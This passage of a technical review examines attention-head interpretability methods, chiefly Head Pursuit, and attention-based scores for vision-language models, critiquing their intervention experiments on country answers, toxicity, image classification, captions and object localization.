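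Ranking by size would cause the opposite problem. As a baseline, Basile and colleagues also ranked heads by the average logit-lens score of the concept's words, which depends on size and sign. The head in the example has an average colour score of 2. A second head that produces $(3, 0, 30)$ for every input has an average colour score of 2.4, so the baseline ranks it higher as a colour head, although colour accounts for only 1% of its squared output and the rest is "seven". This may partly explain why, in the experiment with country names, the baseline found heads that mattered for trivia questions in general. One could multiply the share by the size of the output, or require a minimum of both, but Basile and colleagues do neither.

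### Incomplete lists and words of several tokens

The dictionary limits how accurate a score can be. If the colour list omits "turquoise" and "crimson", a head that specialises in unusual colours may score low. Ambiguous words can make a score too high. "Orange" is also a fruit and "Turkey" is also a bird, and each word has one direction for both meanings, so a food head could score highly for colours or countries. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy lists can bias the selection.

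Leaving a word off the list does less harm when its direction is similar to those of the listed words, as "blue" was to "red" in the example. Basile and colleagues tested this with offensive language, using a partial list of words. Inverting the heads they found generally also reduced offensive words deliberately left off the list, so the selection had captured something broader than the listed words. It is less clear that this would work for a concept whose words have little in common, such as proper names.

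Many words have no row of their own, because the vocabulary splits them into several tokens. A researcher can include all the pieces, keep only the first piece, or drop the word. When the sentiment list included all the pieces, SOMP selected heads in Gemma 3, a VLM from Google, that specialised in producing individual letters and were otherwise unrelated to sentiment. Basile and colleagues solved this problem by restricting that list to single-token words.

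This failure could be repaired because it was easy to see. A list of country names could cause a similar error that is harder to notice. If "South Africa" and "New Zealand" put "South" and "New" in the dictionary, heads for compass points or adjectives would score somewhat too high as country heads. Checking the words SOMP picks for a selected head from the full vocabulary would reveal many of these mistakes, because the unrelated words would be among them.

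### Averaging over the tokens of a prompt

SOMP needs one vector per input, which Basile and colleagues obtained for the trivia questions by averaging each head's output over the prompt. This averaging gives more weight to what a head does throughout the prompt than to what it does only occasionally.

Averaging over tokens can hide a head that acts only at the right moment, which is arguably the most specialised kind. Suppose that at one token of a 40-token prompt, a head writes a vector of length 8 towards "December", and at the other 39 it writes a vector of length 1 towards "the", in an unrelated direction. In the average, the "December" component has length 0.2 and the "the" component has length 0.975, so "December" accounts for 4% of the squared length. If each token had its own row in $H$, "December" would account for 62%.

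Anthropic (2026) introduced HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads in large language models, and gave several reasons why heads are harder to visualise than single neurons. One is that a head's activity extends across the whole context window, the text the model can take in. Another is that heads are "high rank", meaning that their outputs can vary in many independent directions. In Mistral-7B a head has up to 128 such directions, so a label based on five tokens may describe only a small part of what the head does.

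Averaging across token positions also mixes outputs that contribute to different predictions. While a language model processes a question, it predicts the next token at every position, and most of these predictions are about the question's own wording. Only the last position leads directly to the first token of the answer. The averaged output therefore shows what a head writes while the model processes the question, and the researcher has to assume that the head plays the same role when the model generates the answer.

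This assumption is riskier for VLMs, because Basile and colleagues averaged head outputs over the image tokens, where the model has no next word to produce. They cite earlier work in which the logit lens gave meaningful words at image tokens in LLaVA. But a head may write "red" at the patches that show a red bus and do something else when the model writes the caption. Conversely, an average over image tokens would miss a head that moves the colour from the patches to the last token of the question, because that head acts at the last token.

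### Heads whose output resembles no word

SOMP uses the unembedding matrix as its dictionary, which assumes that a head's contribution is a weighted sum of word directions. Basile and colleagues list this linearity as a limitation. Like the logit lens, SOMP also relies on directions keeping their meaning from layer to layer. The method's equations leave out the final normalisation step before the unembedding matrix. In Mistral-7B, this step also rescales each dimension by a learned amount.

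Like the logit lens, SOMP can miss what a middle-layer head writes only for later heads, such as a marker for the subject of a sentence. Such a head can matter a lot and still score low on every list of words. All four labelled heads in Mistral-7B are in the upper half of the network, where you would expect outputs to resemble words more. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) partly tests how often influential heads can't be read as words. It ranked heads by their estimated influence on the answer to a question about an image, then listed the ten highest logit-lens tokens for each of the top five. Some heads clearly promoted the answer, while others were only loosely related to it or mostly encoded the background. Some influential heads had no interpretable meaning in words, but most of the top-ranked ones carried relevant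 meaning.

This is encouraging for Head Pursuit, although five heads per example is a small sample from the top of one ranking. It also shows that a low score is weaker evidence than a high score of what a head writes. A head with a low score for colours may have nothing to do with colour, or it may handle colour in a form unlike any colour word.

### Learning the directions instead

In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a separate transformation for each head to convert its output into scores for vocabulary tokens. These learned transformations could help interpret heads whose output directions do not match the unembedding rows. The paper's preliminary results also suggested that heads have highly specialised roles.

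Trained lenses can require many parameters. If each were a full matrix from 4,096 dimensions to 32,000 tokens, it would have 131 million entries, and lenses for all the heads in Mistral-7B would need about 134 billion, almost twenty times as many as the model has. *Head Pursuit*, by contrast, requires no training, and Basile and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) reports lenses for only one model, GPT2-Small, and leaves open which design and training objective work best. A trained lens might also find an association in the data that the model never uses.

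A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its own dictionary. It represents each of a model's internal vectors with a few active directions out of thousands, then tries to rebuild the original vector from them. If you train one on attention outputs, its directions don't have to correspond to words, so it could in principle describe a signal passed from one head to another. But the directions come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means, usually by examining the inputs that activate it. An SAE trained on a whole layer also doesn't show which head wrote each direction. With a fixed dictionary, you can name a concept first and then look for its heads.

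The two approaches can be combined by having an SAE use matching pursuit to choose its active directions. A LessWrong post, *training matching pursuit saes on llms*, compared these SAEs with conventional ones that had the same number of active directions. The matching-pursuit versions explained more of the variance in every case. The post cautions that this doesn't necessarily make them better for interpretation, because training can improve the reconstruction in ways that make the directions worse. A fixed dictionary avoids this problem, since the rows of the unembedding matrix can't change to fit the data. But a SOMP reconstruction also improves with every atom added, whether or not the atom is related to the head's role.

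## Does changing those heads change what the model says?

A head can score highly for colour words in Head Pursuit without affecting the caption, so its effect still needs to be tested on the running model. Basile and colleagues inverted or amplified the top-ranked heads for a concept, usually 8, 16 or 32 of them, and measured how the output of Mistral-7B and four VLMs changed. They changed the heads at every token position, which affects how the model processes the image and the question as well as how it words the answer.

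Except in the examples, all results below are relative to the unaltered model, so 100% means no change. The figures for random heads are medians over ten layer-matched sets. Several experiments also include the logit-lens ranking as a baseline.

### Country names in trivia answers

Basile and colleagues first looked for country heads in Mistral-7B. They selected the heads using training questions from TriviaQA and tested them on separate questions, telling the model to answer in one to three words. Country names make up just over 6% of the answers in the test set. They scored the model's answers with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

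Inverting 8 heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country. The score on the other questions declined more gradually as more heads were inverted. Inverting the logit-lens heads lowered both scores equally, so those heads matter for answering trivia questions but have no special connection to countries. Inverting random heads had no significant effect according to the paper, though Maiorca calls the effect "limited" in his later account.

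Some decline on the other questions is likely even if the selected heads deal only with countries, because some of those questions name a country. The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is a city, but the model has to process the name "Australia" to find it. Scoring questions that mention no country would help separate this effect from general damage to the model. The experiment also can't distinguish a country head from a head for place names in general, because it doesn't score answers such as cities or rivers separately.

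### Offensive language

In the experiment with offensive language, the researchers gave Mistral-7B two sets of prompts that tend to produce harmful text: RealToxicityPrompts, taken from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, written for the purpose. Another language model, Llama 3.1, picked out the offensive words in Mistral's responses, and the researchers used some of these words to select heads. After inverting the heads, they counted the outputs that a separate classifier judged toxic:

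| Prompts | Heads inverted | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 83% | 91% | 102% |
| | 16 | 67% | 79% | 100% |
| | 32 | 66% | 71% | 113% |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 8 | 83% | 81% | 97% |
| | 16 | 68% | 73% | 95% |
| | 32 | 49% | 68% | 95% |

Both selection methods clearly beat choosing heads at random. Head Pursuit's advantage over the logit lens is less consistent than for countries. The logit lens did slightly better with 8 heads on the engineered prompts, and Head Pursuit's only large lead was with 32 heads on those same prompts.

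With 32 heads inverted, the count of offensive words not on the selection list fell to 72% on the web prompts and 56% on the engineered ones. With only 8 heads inverted, the count on the web prompts did not fall, although the classifier flagged 17% fewer outputs.

Inverting 32 random heads made the responses to web prompts somewhat more toxic. Maiorca suggests this happened because the random sets excluded the heads selected as toxic, and so disrupted non-toxic ones. That exclusion can't explain much, because a random draw would contain few of the 32 selected heads anyway. But some of the remaining heads may help keep the responses non-toxic, so inverting them could increase toxicity.

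The paper reports no measure of fluency for these texts, and a model that writes less coherently might also produce fewer sentences that a classifier recognises as toxic. Maiorca's thesis describes another way to reduce toxicity, LinEAS, which learns small adjustments to a model's activations. The LinEAS tests use the same prompt sets and also check how well the model predicts Wikipedia text and answers exam questions. Similar checks would make the results for inverted heads easier to interpret.

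### Classifying images

Basile and colleagues then tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B on six image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), satellite and aerial images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), and textures (DTD). They listed every class name in the prompt and told the model to answer with exactly one. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right name. They also used the class names as the dictionary for selecting heads.

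Each cell in this table gives the accuracy after inverting 8, 16 and 32 heads:

| Dataset | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 69 / 28 / 12% | 100 / 73 / 14% | 100 / 100 / 99% |
| SVHN | 78 / 25 / 17% | 85 / 27 / 24% | 101 / 100 / 102% |
| GTSRB | 1 / 1 / 3% | 48 / 8 / 7% | 95 / 93 / 88% |
| EuroSAT | 79 / 64 / 42% | 98 / 77 / 66% | 92 / 88 / 74% |
| RESISC45 | 91 / 82 / 46% | 103 / 103 / 48% | 100 / 100 / 93% |
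| DTD | 101 / 94 / 58% | 97 / 104 / 102% | 99 / 99 / 96% |

Changing 16 selected heads cut the model's accuracy by about three quarters on both digit datasets, while changing random heads from the same layers had no effect. For traffic signs, changing 8 heads was enough to eliminate nearly all correct answers.

Texture classification was much harder to disrupt. Inverting 8 selected heads had no effect on DTD, and inverting 16 lowered accuracy by only 6%. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads contribute to this task, so the model can do without some of them. The dictionary could also be a cause. Many texture names are unusual adjectives, such as "cobwebbed", and the vocabulary may split them into pieces that have little to do with texture.

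Changing 32 heads chosen with the logit lens did almost as much damage as changing 32 chosen with Head Pursuit on MNIST, RESISC45 and GTSRB. Head Pursuit's advantage was clearest with smaller sets of heads and on textures, where changing the logit-lens heads had almost no effect at any set size. The random sets match the layers of the Head Pursuit heads, so they are not a proper control for the logit-lens heads, which may be in other layers.

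The researchers repeated the test on three more VLMs. These are the accuracies after inverting 16 selected heads, with the median for random heads in brackets:

| Dataset | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Gemma 3 (12B) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26% (101%) | 1% (99%) | 12% (100%) |
| SVHN | 35% (100%) | 24% (100%) | 24% (101%) |
| GTSRB | 85% (100%) | 7% (91%) | 0% (92%) |
| EuroSAT | 78% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 49% (75%) |
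| RESISC45 | 78% (100%) | 82% (99%) | 75% (95%) |
| DTD | 76% (98%) | 23% (94%) | 44% (81%) |

Changing the selected heads hurt performance more than changing random heads in every case, though the difference was only two points for Gemma 3 on EuroSAT. The result for digits holds in all four models, but textures were not resistant in all of them. Gemma 3's performance fell far more on textures than on satellite pictures.

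Results for larger sets of heads are harder to interpret in the two newer models. Inverting the 32 selected heads lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 0% in both, but inverting 32 random heads also lowered it to 41% in Gemma 3 and 38% in Qwen2.5-VL. Much of the drop would therefore probably have happened with any 32 heads from those layers.

### Which datasets share heads?

If a head handles digits in general, it should be selected for both digit datasets, and inverting it should hurt performance on both. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 13 of the 16 heads selected for MNIST were also selected for SVHN. The selections for the two satellite and aerial datasets shared 9 of 16 heads. Two random sets of 16 from the model's 1,024 heads would share 0.25 heads on average. The digit selections shared no heads with the satellite and aerial selections.

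The shared word list explains part of the overlap between the digit datasets. It matters less for the satellite pictures because EuroSAT has 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, though both include words such as "forest" and "river".

The interventions followed the same pattern. Inverting the 16 heads selected for SVHN lowered accuracy on MNIST to 12%, a larger drop than inverting the heads selected for MNIST itself caused. Inverting the heads selected for satellite pictures left MNIST accuracy at 99–100%. On EuroSAT, inverting the digit heads left accuracy at 90–96%, no worse than inverting random heads. Inverting the heads selected for RESISC45 lowered it to 62%, about the same as inverting EuroSAT's own heads.

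The separation between digits and satellite pictures was not inevitable. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues removed retrieval heads from three language models that were extracting facts from company filings. They selected heads for one of eight tasks at a time and tested all eight. Within each model, removing the heads selected for one task generally hurt the others too. When damage is this general, harm to a second task would be weak evidence that the two tasks share a special mechanism.

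The traffic-sign results for LLaVA-NeXT-7B raise a similar problem. Changing the heads selected for MNIST and SVHN lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 53% and 40%. Basile and colleagues attribute this to the numbers on some signs, which would mean these heads detect numbers in very different kinds of picture. But changing the heads selected for the satellite datasets also lowered accuracy, to 61% and 67%, and the traffic-sign selection shares as many heads with RESISC45, a satellite dataset, as with MNIST. Changing 32 heads lowered accuracy to about the same level with the RESISC45 selection (17%) as with the SVHN selection (16%).

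The digit heads stand out more when the sets are small. With 8 heads, the digit selections lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 58% and 63%, while the satellite and texture selections left it at 79–91%. This is some evidence that numbers link the digit and traffic-sign tasks, but accuracy on traffic signs also seems unusually easy to disrupt.

### Recognising a digit or naming it

A model can fail this classification test because it no longer recognises the digit in the picture, or because it recognises the digit but can't produce its name. The method selects heads by how well the class names explain their output, so it could easily favour heads that help with naming. Inverting those heads also affects how the model processes the list of class names in the prompt.

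With 32 heads inverted, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0% on MNIST. Gemma 3 scored 1% with 16 heads inverted and 11% with 32. Guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the lowest scores suggest that inversion does more than remove information about the digit.

A score well below 10% has two likely explanations. The model may have stopped giving valid answers, for example by writing something other than a digit. Or the inverted heads may have steered it away from the correct digit, which is possible only if the model has information about what that digit is. Publishing the wrong answers would show which explanation is right.

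The paper includes a version of the LLaVA-NeXT-7B experiment that doesn't use the class names to select heads. Instead, another VLM, Mistral-Small-3.1, supplied five keywords for each image, and these became the dictionary. The results were similar, so the method doesn't depend on knowing the labels in advance.

This only partly addresses the problem. The new dictionary may still contain many of the class names, because the instructions called for keywords describing clearly visible content, and "seven" and "digit" are obvious keywords for a picture of a handwritten seven. The method also still selects heads by the words their outputs represent, and the model still has to answer with an exact class name.

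A better test would avoid digit names in both the question and the answer, for example by asking the model whether two pictures contain the same digit. If accuracy stayed high after inverting the digit heads, those heads would mainly be for naming digits. A sharp fall would be evidence that they contribute to recognition, provided the model could still answer other yes-or-no questions about pairs of pictures.

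### Inversion is not removal

Because inversion adds an opposite signal, it can change an answer even when removing the same heads would not. Suppose the selected heads add 1.5 to the score for "red", the rest of the model adds 3.5, and the nearest rival, "brown", has a score of 2.5. The intact model outputs "red", by 5 to 2.5. Without the selected heads, it would still output "red", by 3.5 to 2.5. Inverting them lowers the score for "red" to 2, so the model outputs "brown".

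*Head Pursuit* only inverts or amplifies heads, so it doesn't measure how the models would perform without the selected ones.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) does describe removing heads, in this case those that make a language model favour a distracting answer over the correct one. A search learns which heads to set to zero, at all positions, so that the model favours the correct answer again. The researchers chose to remove 80 heads after weighing the recovered answers against the harm to performance on ordinary prompts. If accuracy improves, the model does better without those heads on the prompts tested. Applying the same procedure to the digit heads would show how much of the loss on MNIST comes from missing information and how much from the reversed signal.

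### Colour, sentiment and quantity words in captions

Basile and colleagues also tried to control the words in captions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B wrote one-sentence captions for photographs from Flickr30k, a dataset with human-written captions. The researchers either inverted the selected heads or multiplied their outputs by 5, then counted the colour, sentiment or quantity words. They checked caption quality with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches the human captions.

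| Concept | Heads | Inverted: words | Inverted: CIDEr | Amplified: words | Amplified: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 8 | 27% | 96% | 153% | 99% |
| | 16 | 18% | 91% | 139% | 92% |
| | 32 | 14% | 80% | 244% | 89% |
| Sentiments | 8 | 10% | 99% | 413% | 93% |
| | 16 | 10% | 98% | 497% | 90% |
| | 32 | 3% | 97% | 457% | 88% |
| Quantity | 8 | 84% | 99% | 116% | 100% |
| | 16 | 10% | 83% | 150% | 93% |
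| | 32 | 9% | 81% | 161% | 90% |

Inverting 16 heads removed at least 82% of the words for each concept, and CIDEr stayed above 80%. Inverting random heads never reduced the median count and raised it by 9–32% for colours and sentiments. Amplifying random heads changed the count by at most 12%.

Head Pursuit did much better than the logit lens here. Inverting 32 heads chosen by the logit lens left 54% of the colour words, compared with 14% for Head Pursuit. Inverting the logit-lens heads didn't reduce sentiment or quantity words at all. Amplifying 32 logit-lens heads for quantity even lowered quantity words to 33%, and CIDEr fell to 54%.

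According to the abstract, editing "as few as 1%" of the heads can "reliably suppress or enhance" a concept. Editing 8 heads (0.8% of the total in this model) was enough for colours and sentiments but barely affected quantity words, which needed 16 heads (1.6%).

The sudden drop in quantity words between 8 and 16 heads also shows that a head's rank is an imperfect guide to its influence. The heads ranked 9 to 16 may matter more than the top 8, or the model may compensate until enough heads are changed. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, 2025) reports that the roles of heads in language models depend on their interactions with other heads. We therefore can't infer what each head does from the effect of changing all 16 together.

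The researchers tried amplifying the 32 colour heads by factors from 2 to 8. As the factor increased, the number of colour words rose smoothly and CIDEr gradually fell. They chose 5 as a reasonable compromise. At factors of 5 or below, CIDEr fell by up to 12%.

### Captions from the other three models

The same approach worked in the other models, but the effects varied in size. With 8 heads, the counts were:

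| Concept | Intervention | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Inverted | 23% | 33% | 14% |
| | Amplified | 132% | 138% | 147% |
| Sentiments | Inverted | 25% | 36% | 60% |
| | Amplified | 731% | 157% | 305% |
| Quantity | Inverted | 41% | 79% | 34% |
| | Amplified | 143% | 115% | 157% |

The sevenfold increase in sentiment words in LLaVA-NeXT-13B probably starts from a small baseline. The sentiment counts published for this model are all multiples of one sixteenth, after rounding, which suggests that the total number of sentiment words rose from only 16 in the original captions to 117. The effect is still much larger than that of changing random heads, but a difference of a few words changes the percentages a lot.

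Inverting more heads did not always remove more colour words. In Gemma 3, inverting 8 colour heads left 33% of the colour words, while inverting 32 left 106% and lowered CIDEr to 68%. Inverting 32 random heads left only 27% of the colour words, but CIDEr fell to 25%. Inverting random heads was therefore not a useful way to remove colours, because the captions also lost most of their agreement with the human descriptions.

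Qwen2.5-VL had a similar problem. Inverting 32 random heads left 51% of the colour words and a CIDEr of 38%, while inverting the 32 selected heads left 44% of the colour words and a CIDEr of 71%. The main advantage of the selected heads was therefore that inverting them did less damage to the rest of the caption. The effect on colour words was much clearer with 8 heads, where inverting the selected heads left 14% of the colour words and inverting random heads left 99%, with CIDEr above 90% in both cases.

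Basile and colleagues point out that Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL have fewer heads, so changing 32 of them affects a larger share of the model. Their published tables leave out settings in which the heads selected by Head Pursuit lowered CIDEr to half its original value or less. Four settings are missing for these two models: 32 sentiment heads in Gemma 3, and 16 sentiment heads, 32 sentiment heads and 32 quantity heads in Qwen2.5-VL.

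### More number words can mean a wrong number

The counts in these experiments include every word on the list, correct or not, so a caption with more colour words does not necessarily describe the picture's colours better. Amplifying 16 quantity heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B changed "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Three people walking two dogs on leashes". This doubled the number of quantity words, but the captions give different numbers of people, so at least one is wrong.

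Another caption changed from "Two men holding a large check" to "Two Two men holding a large check for ten thousand dollars". The repeated "Two" counts as an extra quantity word, although it adds no information. The count would be the same whether or not the amount of money is legible on the cheque.

Inversion can also introduce errors. With the same heads inverted, the captions became "Woman walking dog on leash" and "Man holding a check". The model dropped the number words but also made the plurals singular, so these heads seem to affect grammatical number as well as the listed words. If the original captions were right, the new ones give the wrong number of people and dogs, even though the intervention succeeded by the researchers' measure.

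CIDEr does not solve this problem because it measures agreement in wording across the whole caption, so replacing "two" with "three" may lower the score only slightly. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, amplifying 8 quantity heads raised the number of quantity words by 43% and CIDEr by 3%, but we can't tell from these figures whether the model counted people any better. Testing that would require comparing each number in the captions with the picture, or asking the model how many people the picture shows and scoring its answers.

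## Do heads that look at the right part of an image also pass on what they see?

Head Pursuit identifies specialised heads by their outputs. Most research on vision-language models has instead looked for heads that attend to the right part of the image. Attention weights are convenient for this because each image token corresponds to a known patch of the image. But the weights don't show what a head extracts from that patch, or whether anything useful reaches the later layers.

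### Measuring attention to a region

Most of these methods are variants of one score, as Park, Choi and colleagues showed in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026). Chanho Park led this work, while Junsung Park and colleagues wrote *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*. To compute the score, a researcher chooses a set $Q$ of query positions, where the model should need the visual information, and a set $K$ of image tokens that cover the target region. For one example, the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

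$$\text{score}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t\in Q}\;\sum_{j\in K} A^{l,h}_{t,j}$$

This is the share of its attention that the head sends from those positions to that region, averaged over the positions and then over many examples.

Suppose the bus in a photograph covers two image tokens, and the model's answer, "bright red", is also two tokens long. A head gives the bus tokens weights of 0.3 and 0.2 at the first answer position, and 0.1 and 0.2 at the second. The sums are 0.5 and 0.3, so the head scores their average, 0.4. Some methods instead count how often the most-attended token lies in the region. If that token is a bus token at the first position but the word "colour" in the question at the second, with a weight of 0.35, the head scores 0.5.

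*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the counting version to identify OCR heads, named after optical character recognition, or reading text in an image. According to Chanho Park and colleagues, the method checks whether the token a head attends to most is the right piece of text in the picture while the model writes its answer. This adapts the score for retrieval heads in language models by putting the hidden sentence inside an image. Baek and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on these heads, but only for pictures of text.

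### Heads that attend to the image at all

The broadest possible target region is the whole image. Bi, Guo and colleagues used it in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) to look for "visual heads" in nine versions of LLaVA. They asked 5,700 counting questions with single-digit answers, so they had only one query position to consider.

Total attention to the image gave inconsistent patterns across datasets, so the final score also includes a concentration measure, which is 0 when a head spreads its attention evenly and approaches 1 when it attends to a single token. The score multiplies a head's attention to the image by one plus its concentration, and it weights concentration more heavily in early layers. This offsets the broad attention typical of those layers, but the choice of weights also partly determines which layers the top-ranked heads are in.

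Bi and colleagues then split each model into three groups of layers and masked 20 heads at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking the top visual heads in the early, middle and late layers lowered accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by 24.4, 11.9 and 6.6 points. Masking random heads from the same groups lowered it by 3.3, 2.0 and 1.0 points.

Masking more of the early heads seems to break the model altogether. With the top 50 masked, its accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, fell from 85.5% to 15.6%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. All the benchmarks involve images, so we can't tell from these results whether the heads matter more for pictures than for text.

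The exact figures are also uncertain. Two tables in the paper give different unmasked accuracies for the same models. The paper also reports that, in LLaVA-1.6, masking 50 lower-ranked heads lowered scores on two benchmarks by exactly the same amounts as masking the top 10, which looks like a copying error.

*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) points out that a head can attend strongly to an image without picking out anything in it, if it spreads its attention uniformly. The paper selects heads with both high attention to the image and low entropy, meaning that their attention is concentrated on few tokens.

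### Localization heads

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for concentration in space. Their examples came from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that each describe one object. They used the last token of the phrase as the query position and selected heads as follows:

1. Average each head's total attention to the image over 1,000 examples, and keep the heads above a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B).
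2. For each example, mark the patches that receive more attention than the average patch, and join neighbouring marked patches into groups.
3. Compute the spatial entropy, where $P_i$ is the share of marked patches in group $i$:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

4. Count how often each head has one of the ten lowest entropies.

If all the marked patches form one group, the entropy is 0. Four separate groups of equal size give $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The selection never uses the object's true location, so Kang and colleagues could check the results against it. Heads that passed the last step more often also had attention that overlapped better with the object's outline, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

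They then added up the attention maps of three heads and drew a box around the result. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this found the right object in 86.5% of RefCOCO's validation examples. The best earlier method that needed no training reached 65.0%, and Shikra-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to give object locations, reached 87.0%.

This is strong evidence that the attention weights contain the location. However, an outside procedure extracted it, so the model itself may not depend on those heads. Chanho Park and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether it does.

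### Tokens that attract attention for no visible reason

VLMs often attend strongly to image patches that have nothing to do with the question. *See What You Are Told*, another 2025 paper from the group that described localization heads, named the tokens for these patches visual attention sinks. A common explanation for sinks in general is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

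Sinks affect some scores more than others. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on one patch of empty sky, whatever the question. A score based on total attention to the image ranks this head high. Spatial entropy doesn't exclude it, because a single patch is one group and gets the best possible value of 0. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) reports that the published code for localization heads discards heads that concentrate on the bottom row of the image, but a sink could be elsewhere. A score based on attention to a labelled region is safer, since the sky patch counts only when it lies inside the region.

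A sink's effect on a head's output also depends on the length of its value vector. A token with an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector accounts for this, but it doesn't show what content the vector carries.

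### Following the description from panel to panel

Gandikota and Bau changed the question while keeping the image fixed. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked Qwen3-VL-8B six times what was happening, once for each panel. The gaze score is the attention a head sends from the last token of the prompt to the panel in question, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips:

$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

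Here $A_{k,k}$ is the attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head with 0.6 of its attention on a sink in panel 2 scores only 0.1, because only one question in six is about panel 2. A head that moves the same 0.6 to whichever panel the question is about scores 0.6. A head that spreads all its attention evenly over the strip would still score about 0.17, so the score isn't a pure measure of following the question.

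The top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads lie mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model described the whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text. It moved in the opposite order when the prompt asked for a reverse description.

To test whether these heads influence the text, Gandikota and Bau made the heads ignore every panel but one. Before softmax, they added a very large number to the attention scores of the target panel's tokens and a very large negative number to those of the other panels, leaving attention to words unchanged. They then asked the model for the main action in the strip, and another model judged which panel the answer described. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target panel; picking a panel at random would be right 16.7% of the time. Image heads are those with unusually high attention to the image for their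 layer, which Deng and Yang had used in a method to reduce hallucination.

| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads from layers 20–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Redirecting all 1,152 heads produced nonsense and scored 0.9%. The comparison somewhat favours gaze heads, because only their score uses the panel boundaries that the test also uses. Even so, the three methods find different heads. Only 26 heads appear in the top 100 for both gaze and localization, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

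The random baseline depends on how the heads are chosen and how answers are scored. It rose to 38.6% when the researchers drew the random heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking instead. They also counted any answer almost identical to the unaltered one as a failure, even if it matched the target panel. This rule probably explains how random heads in another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, could score 0.0%.

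Redirecting these heads' attention gives stronger evidence that they pass something on than an attention map does. If their outputs carried nothing about a panel, moving their attention would not change the description. As a group, they therefore either write some of the panel's content or cause later layers to retrieve it. The experiment changes 100 heads at once, so it doesn't show what any single head contributes. It shows that changing these heads can steer the description, but the model might still describe the strip well without them.

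The same heads worked on ordinary photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed them to one object, the model named that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they directed control heads to it.

### Why did redirection fail in LLaVA?

The method scored 60–83% in four sizes of Qwen3-VL and three other models. It reached only 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, compared with 26.7% for random heads, and only 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads form only when developers train the image encoder together with the language model, and they describe the encoders in LLaVA and Bunny as frozen. But Bi and colleagues list LLaVA-1.6 (another name for LLaVA-NeXT) as fully trainable. If that is correct, a frozen encoder does not explain LLaVA-NeXT's low score.

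Despite the failure, LLaVA seems to have heads that attend to the right object, since Kang and colleagues got some of their best results with LLaVA-1.5. The failure may mean that these heads' attention is less tied to the panel number in a question, or that controlling what the model says takes more than these heads.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a later study of how VLMs move through a list, suggests that gaze heads perform only one step in a longer process. Of the 32 heads it identified as taking information from the current item, 23 were among the 100 published gaze heads. That list included only 3 of the 18 heads that perform an earlier step, linking items to their positions, and none of the 16 that set the language of the answer. Attention to the region being described doesn't reveal most of these other heads.

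### Removing the heads that attend to the right object

Visual retrieval heads are the heads that Chanho Park and colleagues found with the summed version of the general score. They asked VLMs to write the coordinates of a box around an object. The query positions were the tokens of the model's own answer, and the target region was the set of image tokens that overlap the true box. They scored each head on 200 RefCOCO examples, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. These are the percentages of RefCOCO objects that each model located correctly:

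| Model | Unaltered | Top 5 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 20 removed | 20 random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

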